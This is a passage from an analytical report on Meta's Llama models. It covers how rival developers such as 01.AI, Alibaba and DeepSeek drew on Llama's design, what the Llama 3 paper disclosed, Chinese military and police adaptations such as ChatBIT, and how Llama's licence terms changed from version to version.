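| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the signal before each step of a layer instead of after it, which makes training more stable | Several groups, among them Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia |
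| Grouped-query attention | Lets several parts of the attention operation share the same stored data about earlier tokens, which saves memory when the model runs | Google Research, 2023 |

Chinese researchers thus invented one of the four and helped establish another. According to EleutherAI, the original transformer team had already used pre-normalisation but described it inconsistently. Llama's rescaling formula, RMSNorm, comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), whom Touvron and colleagues credit.

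Yi does draw on some of Meta's research, however. SwiGLU refines the gated linear unit, a component that Facebook researchers published in 2017. *Yi* (2024), the technical report that 01.AI issued two weeks after the newspaper article, also credits Xiong and colleagues (2023), a team at Meta, with the adjustment to the rotary embeddings that let Yi handle texts of up to 200,000 tokens. 01.AI used CCNet, a program that Facebook researchers released in 2019, for the first stage of cleaning its web data. All of this reached 01.AI through papers and ordinary software, so 01.AI would have had it even if Meta had withheld Llama's weights.

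### Whether 01.AI copied any weights

Two developers who train the same architecture start from different random weights and normally use different text, so their finished weights have almost nothing in common. Yi-34B's architecture therefore can't show where its weights came from.

Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was derived from the other. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its base, so the values in corresponding matrices correlate strongly, while the correlation between independently trained models should be close to zero. A developer could hide a copy by shuffling the units inside each layer, which doesn't change the model's answers, so a careful investigator would match up the units before comparing the weights. Anyone can do this for Yi and Llama, because both sets of weights are public. Saved versions of Yi from successive stages of training would also be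 good evidence that it was trained from scratch, since they would show the model improving from random weights. EleutherAI's rebuttal includes neither a weight comparison nor saved versions from training.

Yi-34B's published dimensions alone make it unlikely that 01.AI copied Meta's weights. Yi-34B represents each token by 7,168 numbers. The four LLaMA models that Touvron and colleagues describe use 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192, and no Llama 2 model has a width between the last two. Meta's matrices therefore don't fit into Yi-34B. 01.AI would have had to enlarge them or cut them down and then continue training, which is possible but would be an odd way to save money.

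The dimensions are less useful for checking whether the smaller Yi-6B copied Llama's weights. It has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same as LLaMA-7B, so some of the matrices could be the same size in both. It differs in its vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice as large as LLaMA's, and its grouped-query attention, which Meta used only in the largest Llama 2 model. A sceptic would need to compare the weights themselves. Still, neither the newspaper nor anyone in the thread produced any evidence of copying, and *Yi* describes in detail how 01.AI pretrained both models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese.

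Using Llama's architecture did not reduce 01.AI's cost of training Yi-34B. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, the training took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as LLaMA-13B and slightly more than Meta's largest LLaMA. On the processors Meta used, at the same efficiency, it would have taken about 1.1 million processor-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

### What the architecture was worth to 01.AI

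*Yi* acknowledges that the model's code is based on LLaMA's implementation, and 01.AI thanks the Llama community for reducing the effort of building from scratch. No one outside Google could have borrowed code from PaLM in that way, so EleutherAI goes too far when it equates Llama with PaLM.

Reusing Llama's design saves a team some trial and error. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a review of how open-weight models differ from one another, summarizes earlier work by Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared program and found that most did not improve it. A team that designs its own variant will therefore probably use some of its computing time on changes that don't help. Llama gave such a team a combination that had already worked at 65 billion parameters. But 01.AI ran extensive architectural experiments of its own before concluding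 that a standard design would do, so it seems to have used Llama partly as a starting point for tests and not only as a substitute for them.

Compatibility with Llama was a separate benefit, because once the two names matched, people could run, compress and fine-tune Yi with programs written for Llama. This made Yi more attractive to users and led to more derivatives, though it did little to help 01.AI pretrain the model. EleutherAI accepts this point and adds that Meta also benefits, since developers who depart from Llama's conventions are now at a disadvantage.

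Llama's influence is hard to measure by counting the models that resemble it. Türkoğlu examined 164 language-model architectures in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library, and found that 47 of them reuse blocks of Llama's code. Llama supplies 80 of the 288 reused blocks, while the next largest source, DeepSeek-V3, supplies 13. But since about 2024 the library's maintainers have encouraged contributors to write each new model as an edit of an older one. A model may therefore contain Llama's code because that was the easiest way to add the model to the library, regardless of whether its designers drew on Llama.

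### Qwen and DeepSeek

Alibaba acknowledged from the start that its Qwen models drew on LLaMA's design. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had adopted the approach of LLaMA, which they described as widely regarded as the top open-source model. Several of the modifications they listed, including rotary embeddings, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, were already in LLaMA. The clearest change to the layers was in the attention operation, where they added constants called biases to help the model handle texts longer than those in its training.

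Alibaba did the rest of the work itself. Bai and colleagues took a public vocabulary from OpenAI, extended it with Chinese and other words to about 152,000 tokens, and trained three models from scratch on between 2.2 and 3 trillion tokens. The largest has 14 billion parameters and the same width and number of layers as Llama 2 13B, so comparing the two gives a rough test of how much the architecture matters.

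| Test (%) | Llama 2 13B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam in English | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| C-Eval, multiple-choice exam in Chinese | 41.4 | 72.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 18.9 | 32.3 |

Models with nearly the same design can evidently differ a great deal, which supports EleutherAI's view that the training data matters more. Some of the gap may come from Alibaba's decision to mix examples of instructions and answers into Qwen's pretraining text, which favours Qwen in tests even though Alibaba removed examples that overlapped with the test questions. But those examples are also training data, and Alibaba could not have got them from Llama.

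Alibaba stayed close to Llama's design for a long time. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) still lists rotary embeddings, SwiGLU, RMSNorm and pre-normalisation, as well as grouped-query attention, which Alibaba had adopted in Qwen2. For Qwen3, in 2025, the company dropped the biases and added a normalisation step inside the attention operation. By Türkoğlu's count, that step takes two new lines of code and two altered ones in the Transformers library. Such a small edit can still have a large effect on training, so the line count is a poor measure of what Alibaba's engineers contributed.

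Qwen3.5 moved further from Llama's design. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses full attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token, so long texts take much less computation to process. Qwen3.5 still uses rotary embeddings and RMSNorm, but renaming two tensors would not be enough to load it into software written for Llama.

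DeepSeek also started with a design close to Llama's but moved away from it sooner. The layers of its first general-purpose model, DeepSeek LLM, released in January 2024, largely follow LLaMA's, including pre-normalisation, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. DeepSeek trained the model from scratch on two trillion tokens, with its own vocabulary and its own schedule for how much each training step changed the model. It also fitted its own rules for dividing a computing budget between parameters and text. Four months later, DeepSeek-V2 used a new form of attention that compresses the stored data about earlier tokens. In place of most of the ordinary feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, it used a mixture of experts, a set of many smaller networks of which only a few run for any one token. The base model behind R1 has this later design, so little of R1's architecture comes from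 Llama.

Other developers were still starting from Llama's design at that time and afterwards. *ChuXin* (2024) and *Xmodel-LM Technical Report* (2024) describe small models with the Llama 2 layout. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on its own Ascend processors, with a basic architecture "similar to Llama 3". Huawei changed the normalisation and the way it chose the initial random values of the parameters, because very deep models tend to become unstable during training. It reports better results than Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama on almost all major language tasks.

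### What the Llama 3 paper disclosed

The first LLaMA paper included a fair amount about data but little about running a very large training job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, covers that subject in much more detail. It explains many of the decisions behind the 405-billion-parameter model, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developers removed duplicate web text at three levels. At the finest level, they deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, which improved scores despite removing some good text. They also used Llama 2 to classify whether sample pages met a written quality standard, then trained a much smaller model to do the same for the whole collection with less computation. The final text was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% program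 code and 8% languages other than English.

The paper also describes a test of whether a new dataset is useful that takes little computing. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset, while reducing the size of the adjustments to the model's weights to zero. If the model's scores rose, the dataset was useful. This final stage of training, called annealing, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K by 24% when it included that test's practice questions, but made almost no difference to the largest model.

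To choose the size of that largest model, Meta first trained many small ones, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a rule to the results:

N*(C) = A × C^α

Here C is the number of operations available and N* is the best number of training tokens. Meta gives α as 0.53 and A as 0.29, and reports that the rule gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. With C at 3.8 × 10²⁵, however, the printed constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens, and rounding explains only part of the difference. A developer could copy the procedure but would have to train its own small models to get reliable numbers. Those numbers needn't be exact, because Meta also found that the exact balance between parameters and tokens matters little at large compute budgets.

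Few companies had written so frankly about hardware failures. Over 54 days on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, the training job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, and it attributes about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because all the processors work in step, one failure can stop the whole job. Meta's software restarted the job automatically in nearly every case, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. The processors still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

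After pretraining, the team trained the model further in six rounds. In each round, people compared answers from recent versions of the model, and a reward model learned from their choices. The latest version then wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned on those answers before applying DPO. They give the settings for both fine-tuning and DPO. They also report that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming answers did not help and could make it worse, until they ran the code and kept only the answers that passed the tests. Knowing this could save other developers some money.

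Meta withheld material that would have saved a rival more work than what it published. The paper gives the proportions of the pretraining text by subject but, unlike the first LLaMA paper, doesn't name the sources. Meta also didn't release the text itself, the human comparisons or the full training code.

### Who used the disclosures

Some developers cite the Llama 3 paper for particular techniques. For example, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes a term that Tencent added to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO alone can make both answers less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls more. The added term directly rewards the model for the better answer, and the paper cites Meta's paper and one other for similar approaches. Meta had taken the idea from work published earlier that year, so Tencent could have found it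 without Llama 3.

ByteDance used Meta's failure figures to explain why it built a system for diagnosing faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports, citing Meta, that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. That figure divides 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs. Counting only the unexpected interruptions that Meta blamed on hardware gives one about every four hours. ByteDance had also recorded over 100 failures in several weeks on 12,288 of its own processors, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey. The survey also gives failure rates for several other training projects, including BLOOM, an open model trained on 384 processors.

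A third example is Lucie-7B, a multilingual model whose developers tracked GSM8K scores during annealing. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) cites Meta's paper for the practice. The broader method, a final phase of training on better data, was already public. *Zamba* (2024) names MiniCPM, a Chinese model, as the first whose developers openly discussed it in detail.

These borrowings are modest, and in each case the developer could also draw on another published source or its own experience. Citations probably understate the paper's use, because an engineer can copy a filter threshold or avoid repeating a failed experiment without citing the paper. Meta also learned from Chinese developers. It describes the pipelines that extracted code and mathematics from web pages for Llama 3 as similar to DeepSeek's.

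## Military and police adaptations of Llama in China

Researchers in China's military, arms industry and police have mostly used Llama's weights, not just its design. They wanted models for particular jobs, and fine-tuning spared them the cost of pretraining. A downloaded model can also run on a network with no outside connection, which matters more to a military than to most companies.

Almost everything outsiders know about this work comes from papers, patent applications and company publicity, which are better evidence of what people tried than of what they used. The best-documented case is ChatBIT, which became widely known on 1 November 2024 through Pomfret and Pang's Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, and an article by Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington.

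### ChatBIT

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a model for dialogue and question answering on military subjects. They meant it for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news reports, websites and social media. They argue that demand for this analysis is growing, but that existing language models produce made-up facts so often that military analysts can't use their output directly.

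Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, work at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), which presumably gave the model its name. One is at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, belong to separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Cheung credits ChatBIT to researchers from the academy and omits BIT, where half the team works. The paper appeared in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, but the journal's record lists only one funder, the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a municipal body. PLA researchers clearly took part, but it is less clear that the PLA commissioned the model.

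The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B. Cheung cites their paper in his account of LoRA, so they probably used that cheaper method. The $40 example given earlier used the same number of dialogues, so even if the team's were several times longer, computing would have cost no more than hundreds of dollars with either method. A small university group could afford that without special funding, so ChatBIT is weak evidence of how much the PLA was investing in Llama.

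Cheung describes two of the paper's sample questions. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna-13B, the team's comparison chatbot, gave a wrong answer. Asked about measures of how much a weapon system contributes to combat power, ChatBIT gave an in-depth explanation and Vicuna a superficial one. An analyst might otherwise look up such questions in a reference work. The team chose these examples itself, so they don't show how often ChatBIT gets such questions wrong.

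According to Cheung, the researchers present these results as a sign that ChatBIT is ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. In the passage that Pomfret and Pang quote, the researchers are more cautious and describe strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making as future uses, after "technological refinement". Pomfret and Pang add that the researchers did not say whether the model had been put into service, and that Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Neither Cheung nor Pomfret and Pang identified a military unit that used it.

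Some of Geng's colleagues at the Military Science Information Research Center were more doubtful about the technology. In *The impact of multi-modal large language models on open-source audio-visual information research*, published in the same issue of the journal, Wu, Guo and Hou (2024) judged that models able to handle sound and images were still some way from direct use. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, cites a February 2024 article in which other researchers at the center warned of catastrophic consequences if armed forces built ChatGPT-like systems into command and control.

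### What ChatBIT's scores mean

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on four standard measures, and ChatBIT scored higher on all of them. Each measure counts the words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer the testers treat as correct.

BLEU, which IBM researchers devised for machine translation, starts from the answer. It takes the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the score is:

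BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b lowers the score of answers that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE came from research on automatic summaries and, in its original form, measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that the answer contains, and ROUGE-2 is the share of its pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

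| Measure | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.59 |

The points must be on a scale from 0 to 100, since the alternative scale stops at 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these small leads that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information about military matters. An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a tester asks where the US Army Research Laboratory is headquartered, and the reference answer is "Its headquarters is in Adelphi, Maryland."

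| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Its headquarters is in Baltimore, Maryland." | No | 83% | 60% | 83% |
| "The Army runs it from Adelphi." | Yes | 17% | 0% | 17% |

The wrong answer scores far higher because it repeats the reference's phrasing. Over many questions such accidents partly cancel out, and a more accurate model will tend to use more of the right names and terms. But fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by teaching it how the reference answers are worded. If the test questions came from the same collection as ChatBIT's training records, ChatBIT had been trained on the expected style and Vicuna had not, so a lead of two or three points could have arisen even if ChatBIT was no more accurate on military matters. The measure is especially ill-suited to a project whose stated aim was to reduce invented facts, because one false name or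 number hardly affects the score.

Vicuna-13B was also a weak baseline, a general chatbot more than a year old when the ChatBIT paper appeared. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the model, warned that it was poor at reasoning and mathematics and might get facts wrong. The model also inherited LLaMA's weak grasp of Chinese. Comparing ChatBIT with a LLaMA model already adapted to Chinese, such as the 2023 Chinese Alpaca, would have better separated the effect of the military records from the effect of learning to answer in Chinese. Comparing it with a Chinese model such as Qwen would have shown whether LLaMA was a sensible base.

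Pomfret and Pang made a more flattering comparison, writing that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The 90% figure is Vicuna's own result, and it compares Vicuna with ChatGPT, not GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang's wording could easily lead readers to conclude that ChatBIT nearly matched OpenAI's best model of the time. Vicuna's 90% and ChatBIT's lead also cannot be combined to estimate how close ChatBIT came to ChatGPT, because the two tests used different questions and measured different things.

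Weak tests are a problem for the PLA as well as for outside observers. Haver describes several possible outcomes of the PLA's trials of generative AI, two of which are intelligence failures caused by the PLA mistaking bad results for good ones. An officer who took ChatBIT's scores as proof of accuracy would make that kind of mistake.

### Which Llama model ChatBIT came from

News reports disagree about ChatBIT's base model, and the Reuters story itself differs between outlets. One version by Pomfret and Pang says the researchers used Llama 2 13B, "released in February 2023". The Japan Times (2024) omits the date and refers to "an earlier Llama 2 13B", while Pakistan Today's text has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung writes that the 13-billion-parameter model was based on Llama 2, but also says that it was trained on a trillion tokens and that Meta introduced it in early 2023.

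ChatBIT almost certainly came from the original LLaMA rather than Llama 2. Meta released the original in February 2023, when Llama 2 did not yet exist. The trillion tokens also fit the original, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B, with the capital letters Meta used for the first generation, and Haver also gives the base as Llama 13B. The comparison with Vicuna doesn't help identify the version, because Vicuna's developers had released a version built on Llama 2 in August 2023.

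*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a July 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still made the mistake of naming Llama-2-13b as the base. It also described ChatBIT as designed to support battlefield intelligence and operational decision-making, without mentioning that the published tests covered only question answering.

The version matters because anyone could download Llama 2, whereas Meta offered the original LLaMA only to approved researchers. Zhang's team may have had approval through one of the universities, but more probably they used a copy that spread after the March 2023 leak. If so, ChatBIT is mainly evidence of what happens when restricted weights leak, and weaker evidence about the effects of Meta's later decision to let anyone download Llama 2.

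The original LLaMA was also an old model by the time the paper appeared in June 2024, two months after Meta released Llama 3. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters, in the version of the story that Pakistan Today carried, that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. The model was outdated, but it was not the only version involved, since the same Reuters story reported that researchers at a Chinese aircraft maker had used Llama 2.

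### Jamming, simulated forces and police work

In October 2024, a Chinese journal published a paper by Peng Haojie and three co-authors on training software to protect an aircraft by jamming enemy radar. Cheung attributes the work to experts at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC). AVIC is one of the country's largest defence companies, and the United States has designated it as having ties to the PLA. The researchers combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulated environment and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Broadly, the language model chose the overall approach and the agent handled moment-to-moment reactions.

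The combined system raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent in simulation. This gain is hard to translate into military terms because the researchers define the reward, usually by adding points for things they want and subtracting points for things they don't. A 25 percent rise therefore doesn't mean that 25 percent more aircraft would survive. The simulated radar also behaves as its programmers expect, while a real opponent would change tactics. Cheung reports that the agent wasted fewer actions and jammed successfully more often in the simulation, but mentions no tests on actual equipment, which would provide much stronger evidence.

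Chen was probably describing the same research when he reported in the South China Morning Post that a language model could command a drone with electronic weapons. He wrote that the model outperformed both reinforcement learning and experienced human experts in tests, and that the research was the first published work to apply a language model directly to weapons. However, the title of Peng's paper and the passage that Pomfret and Pang quote both refer to training jamming strategies. Llama may have been useful only while the agent was learning. If so, it would not need to run aboard an aircraft, where its slow responses would be a serious handicap.

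Researchers at an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO presented a paper at a systems engineering conference in August 2024 on computer-generated forces, the software-controlled units that fill out a military exercise or war game. Conventional software for these units tends to follow fixed scripts, which trainees learn to predict. A language model could write more varied scripts and adjust them to terrain, threats and the enemy's movements. Cheung reproduces a diagram from the paper that shows a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But he reports only what the researchers expect such models to do and gives no measured results, so on his account the paper is best read as a proposal.

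Still, the application seems realistic, perhaps more so than jamming. A simulated enemy that occasionally behaves oddly does little harm, and the instructors can stop the exercise. That makes war games an attractive place for a military to try out language models before trusting them with more serious tasks.

Police researchers published two relevant papers in 2024. One, from June, discusses large models in "smart policing" generally. The other, published in August in the journal of Zhejiang Police College, draws on the experience of police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. Cheung describes mostly clerical uses. A Llama-based model would pull important details out of reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, giving officers more time for emergencies. It could also go through social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to suggest which cases to prioritise.

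In the heading for this part of his article, Cheung says Llama-based models have been "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but in the text he writes that researchers are studying both. His account of Yueqing is evidence of a pilot at most, and he doesn't report how well the model worked or how many officers used it.

Of these uses, police work is probably where a Llama model from 2023 or 2024 could most easily have been useful. Such models could already summarise and sort text well, and a police force needs no simulator or special hardware to try one. The possible harm also differs, because a police model that reads thousands of social media posts can extend surveillance even if it makes many mistakes, while poor advice from a military model mostly endangers the force that relies on it.

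Cheung writes that researchers adapting Llama have built training data from classified documents, added real-time operational data, and taken feedback from military personnel. If true, this would be more serious than anything in these papers. ChatBIT's records, by contrast, came from the internet. But Cheung's footnote cites the June paper on smart policing, which is an unlikely source for how the military handles secrets, so the claim is doubtful unless someone finds a better source.

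### Patents and a commercial product

Haver's study uses more types of sources than the reports of November 2024, because she searched patent applications and military purchasing records as well as papers. She concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" used models from Meta and other developers to build intelligence tools. Recorded Future takes this phrase from US intelligence agencies' standards, where it means a probability of roughly 80 to 95 percent. Three of the patent applications she lists name Llama.

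| Filed | Applicant | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Systems Engineering Institute, Academy of Military Science | Summarising intelligence from public sources | Llama and Llama 2; models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Baidu and Alibaba; ChatGLM-6B |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images on request | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, a version for programming |
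| December 2024 | Military Science Information Research Center, Academy of Military Science | Writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen and a model from the Chinese company Baichuan |

A patent application is weaker evidence of use than a paper with test results. Applicants describe what an invention could do, and they often list many interchangeable parts so that rivals can't avoid the patent by swapping one. The September application, for example, lists Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models that DeepMind never released, so the inventors can't have used everything they named. The October application is stronger evidence that Llama was used, because it refers repeatedly to two particular Llama models. Both are small enough to run on a single good processor, which fits the PLA's interest in models for places with limited computing power.

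Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, is also named on the December application. According to Haver's summary, the application argues that general-purpose models lack the understanding and judgement needed for military work on public sources, and that fine-tuning can supply them. The ChatBIT paper made the same argument. At least one institute of the Academy of Military Science was evidently still interested in adapting open models six months after ChatBIT, but by then Llama was only one of five candidates.

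Other parts of the same defence industry chose a different base model, ChatGLM, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University developed. In October 2024 a NORINCO research institute applied for a patent on a ChatGLM-based military language model that would help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The design is far more elaborate than ChatBIT's, with training data from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images as well as public sources.

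DataExa, a private contractor that counts several PLA commands among its clients, has also mentioned Llama in its publicity. The company sells Tianji, which it describes as China's first military large model and recommends for more than 70 uses, from combat command to coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. In October 2023 it said it had developed Tianji on a platform that included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. A video from the following month shows that Tianji's intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM, and a patent application from September 2024 uses Alibaba's Qwen as its starting model. DataExa may have used Llama for another part of the product or only tested it.

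Haver did not check whether any of these systems work as described. She warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate their effectiveness and play down their faults, and she advises readers to treat their information sceptically. This applies most strongly to DataExa, which is selling a product. Academic researchers have a weaker form of this incentive, since papers that report an improvement are easier to publish.

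Purchasing records come closer to showing actual use, because a buyer has to spend money. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the records of the PLA and the defence industry, most from late 2023 onwards. She judged that three cases probably involved technology for intelligence work: a service for collecting and analysing internet data, a system to detect outbreaks of infectious disease, and a set of tools that a shipbuilding institute wanted to connect to OpenAI's technology. In fifteen other cases, the documents were too vague for her to tell. Her descriptions of the three cases mention no Llama model. The records often don't name the underlying model, so some could involve a Llama derivative, but nobody has found one.

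### How much the evidence proves

Cheung told Reuters that the papers were the first substantial evidence of PLA experts "systematically researching" open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. The material that Haver later collected supports most of this claim. Within about a year, several institutes of the Academy of Military Science and the PLA's main technical university worked on adapting language models for news briefs, satellite images and intelligence summaries. It is less certain that anyone coordinated this work. Separate teams in many countries were fine-tuning Llama for their own purposes at the time because it was available and well documented.

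The word "especially" is harder to defend. Cheung was looking for uses of Llama, so he naturally found them. Haver looked for generative AI of any kind and found Llama alongside Chinese and closed American models. Cheung's conclusion that the adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities" also goes well beyond his evidence. The best results he cites are gains of a few points in word overlap and higher rewards in a simulation.

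Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT was significant. She called its 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and asked what the researchers had actually achieved. As a Meta executive, she had an interest in playing the case down, and her comparison is a little misleading because ChatBIT's records were used only for fine-tuning. At 500 tokens each, they would total 50 million tokens, 1/20,000 of what Meta used to pretrain LLaMA-13B, but Vicuna's makers had fine-tuned their model on even fewer conversations. Critics object to the release of weights because it lets developers skip pretraining.

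Pineau's doubt is still reasonable. A set of records that size can teach a model some specialised facts and the style of a military analyst. But strategic planning and command decisions depend far more on reasoning, which had to come mainly from the base model. A better objection would have been that the tests were too weak to show what the records had added.

William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it made little difference whether Meta had released its models. "Can you keep them out of the cookie jar?" he asked of China, and said he didn't see how. He pointed to the close collaboration between leading Chinese and American scientists. His centre had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI.

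These facts explain why China could not be kept from learning how to build language models, but they bear less directly on weights. Scientists who collaborate exchange ideas and methods, but Zhang's team got a finished model, which collaboration alone would not have given them. The leak of the original LLaMA supports Hannas better, since it defeated Meta's attempt to restrict the model. Haver likewise sees no simple way for export controls to keep open weights from military users. Closed models offer only partial protection. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and finds that military researchers have trained their own models on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

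Even if withholding weights can't keep China out completely, it might still delay users with few alternatives, such as a city police force. None of the Chinese papers tested what would have happened without Llama, so they don't settle this part of the dispute.

The public record is also skewed toward less sensitive work, because the PLA has no reason to publish its most sensitive systems. It may have used Llama in ways that outsiders will never learn about. For the same reason, if the PLA had come to depend on ChatBIT, it probably would not have let the researchers describe the base model, dataset size and test results in a journal. ChatBIT was therefore more likely a research project than an early version of a working system, though a later version could have been developed differently in secret.

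More recent reports on the PLA's use of AI focus on other models. *Artificial Eyes* described a rapid turn to DeepSeek in early 2025. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of an investigation by two US House committees, names DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax as models that the PLA has used or explored, but does not mention Llama. The investigators found procurement records in which the military sought servers able to run such models for a command system. These records are stronger evidence of planned use than anything yet published about ChatBIT.

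## Meta's licence terms and use by the United States and its allies

Meta never permitted the Chinese military projects. Every Llama licence since 2023 has banned military use, and Meta has announced exceptions only for the United States and its allies. The ban probably restrained American defence contractors more than it restrained researchers linked to the PLA.

### The terms, version by version

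The original models of February 2023 had the strictest terms. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed only non-commercial research. It banned use for military purposes, nuclear technology, biometric processing and surveillance, including research on surveillance. These bans also covered derivatives and any text the model produced. Nobody on a government list of restricted parties could use or download the model, and any breach ended the licence automatically.

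Meta opened Llama 2 to businesses in July 2023, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The count included affiliated companies' users but covered only the calendar month before the release, so a start-up that later passed the limit would be unaffected. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals.

With Llama 2, Meta moved the military ban from the licence itself to a separate acceptable use policy. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". This list appears under a heading about activities that risk death or injury, so a lawyer could argue that software for military payrolls is allowed. Meta seems to read the ban more broadly, because it later announced special permission for uses as mild as summarising aircraft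 maintenance documents.

The newer policy does not mention surveillance. Its closest rule forbids collecting sensitive personal information without the rights and consents required by law, which would hardly restrain police acting under their own country's laws. Chinese police who adapted Llama 3 to search social media posts might therefore have broken none of Meta's terms, although the 2023 licence clearly forbade such work.

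Meta also changed its rule on distillation. Its Llama 2 licence did not let developers use the model or its outputs to "improve any other large language model", and Llama 3 kept the rule. Researchers were unsure whether "improve" covered, for example, having Llama grade another model's answers. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a 2024 comparison, marks the changes Meta made in July 2024. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, developers may now train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta made the change when it released the 405-billion-parameter model, the first Llama large enough to be attractive for training other models.

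| Version | Who may use it | Military use | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Approved researchers, for non-commercial research | Forbidden | Only for non-commercial research |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Anyone, but companies above 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Forbidden | Forbidden, except to improve the same Llama version or its derivatives |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | As for Llama 2, but without rights for EU-based developers to most models that handle images | Forbidden | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |

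The two open models that Meta released in 2026 have very different terms. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that the small Muse Glimmer came out under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence does not limit the purpose of use, so it does not ban military use.

Muse Spark Open, a much larger model released in October 2026, has its own licence. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their software for free, but must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. A company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. The licence again prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

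### Why the terms did not stop the PLA-linked researchers

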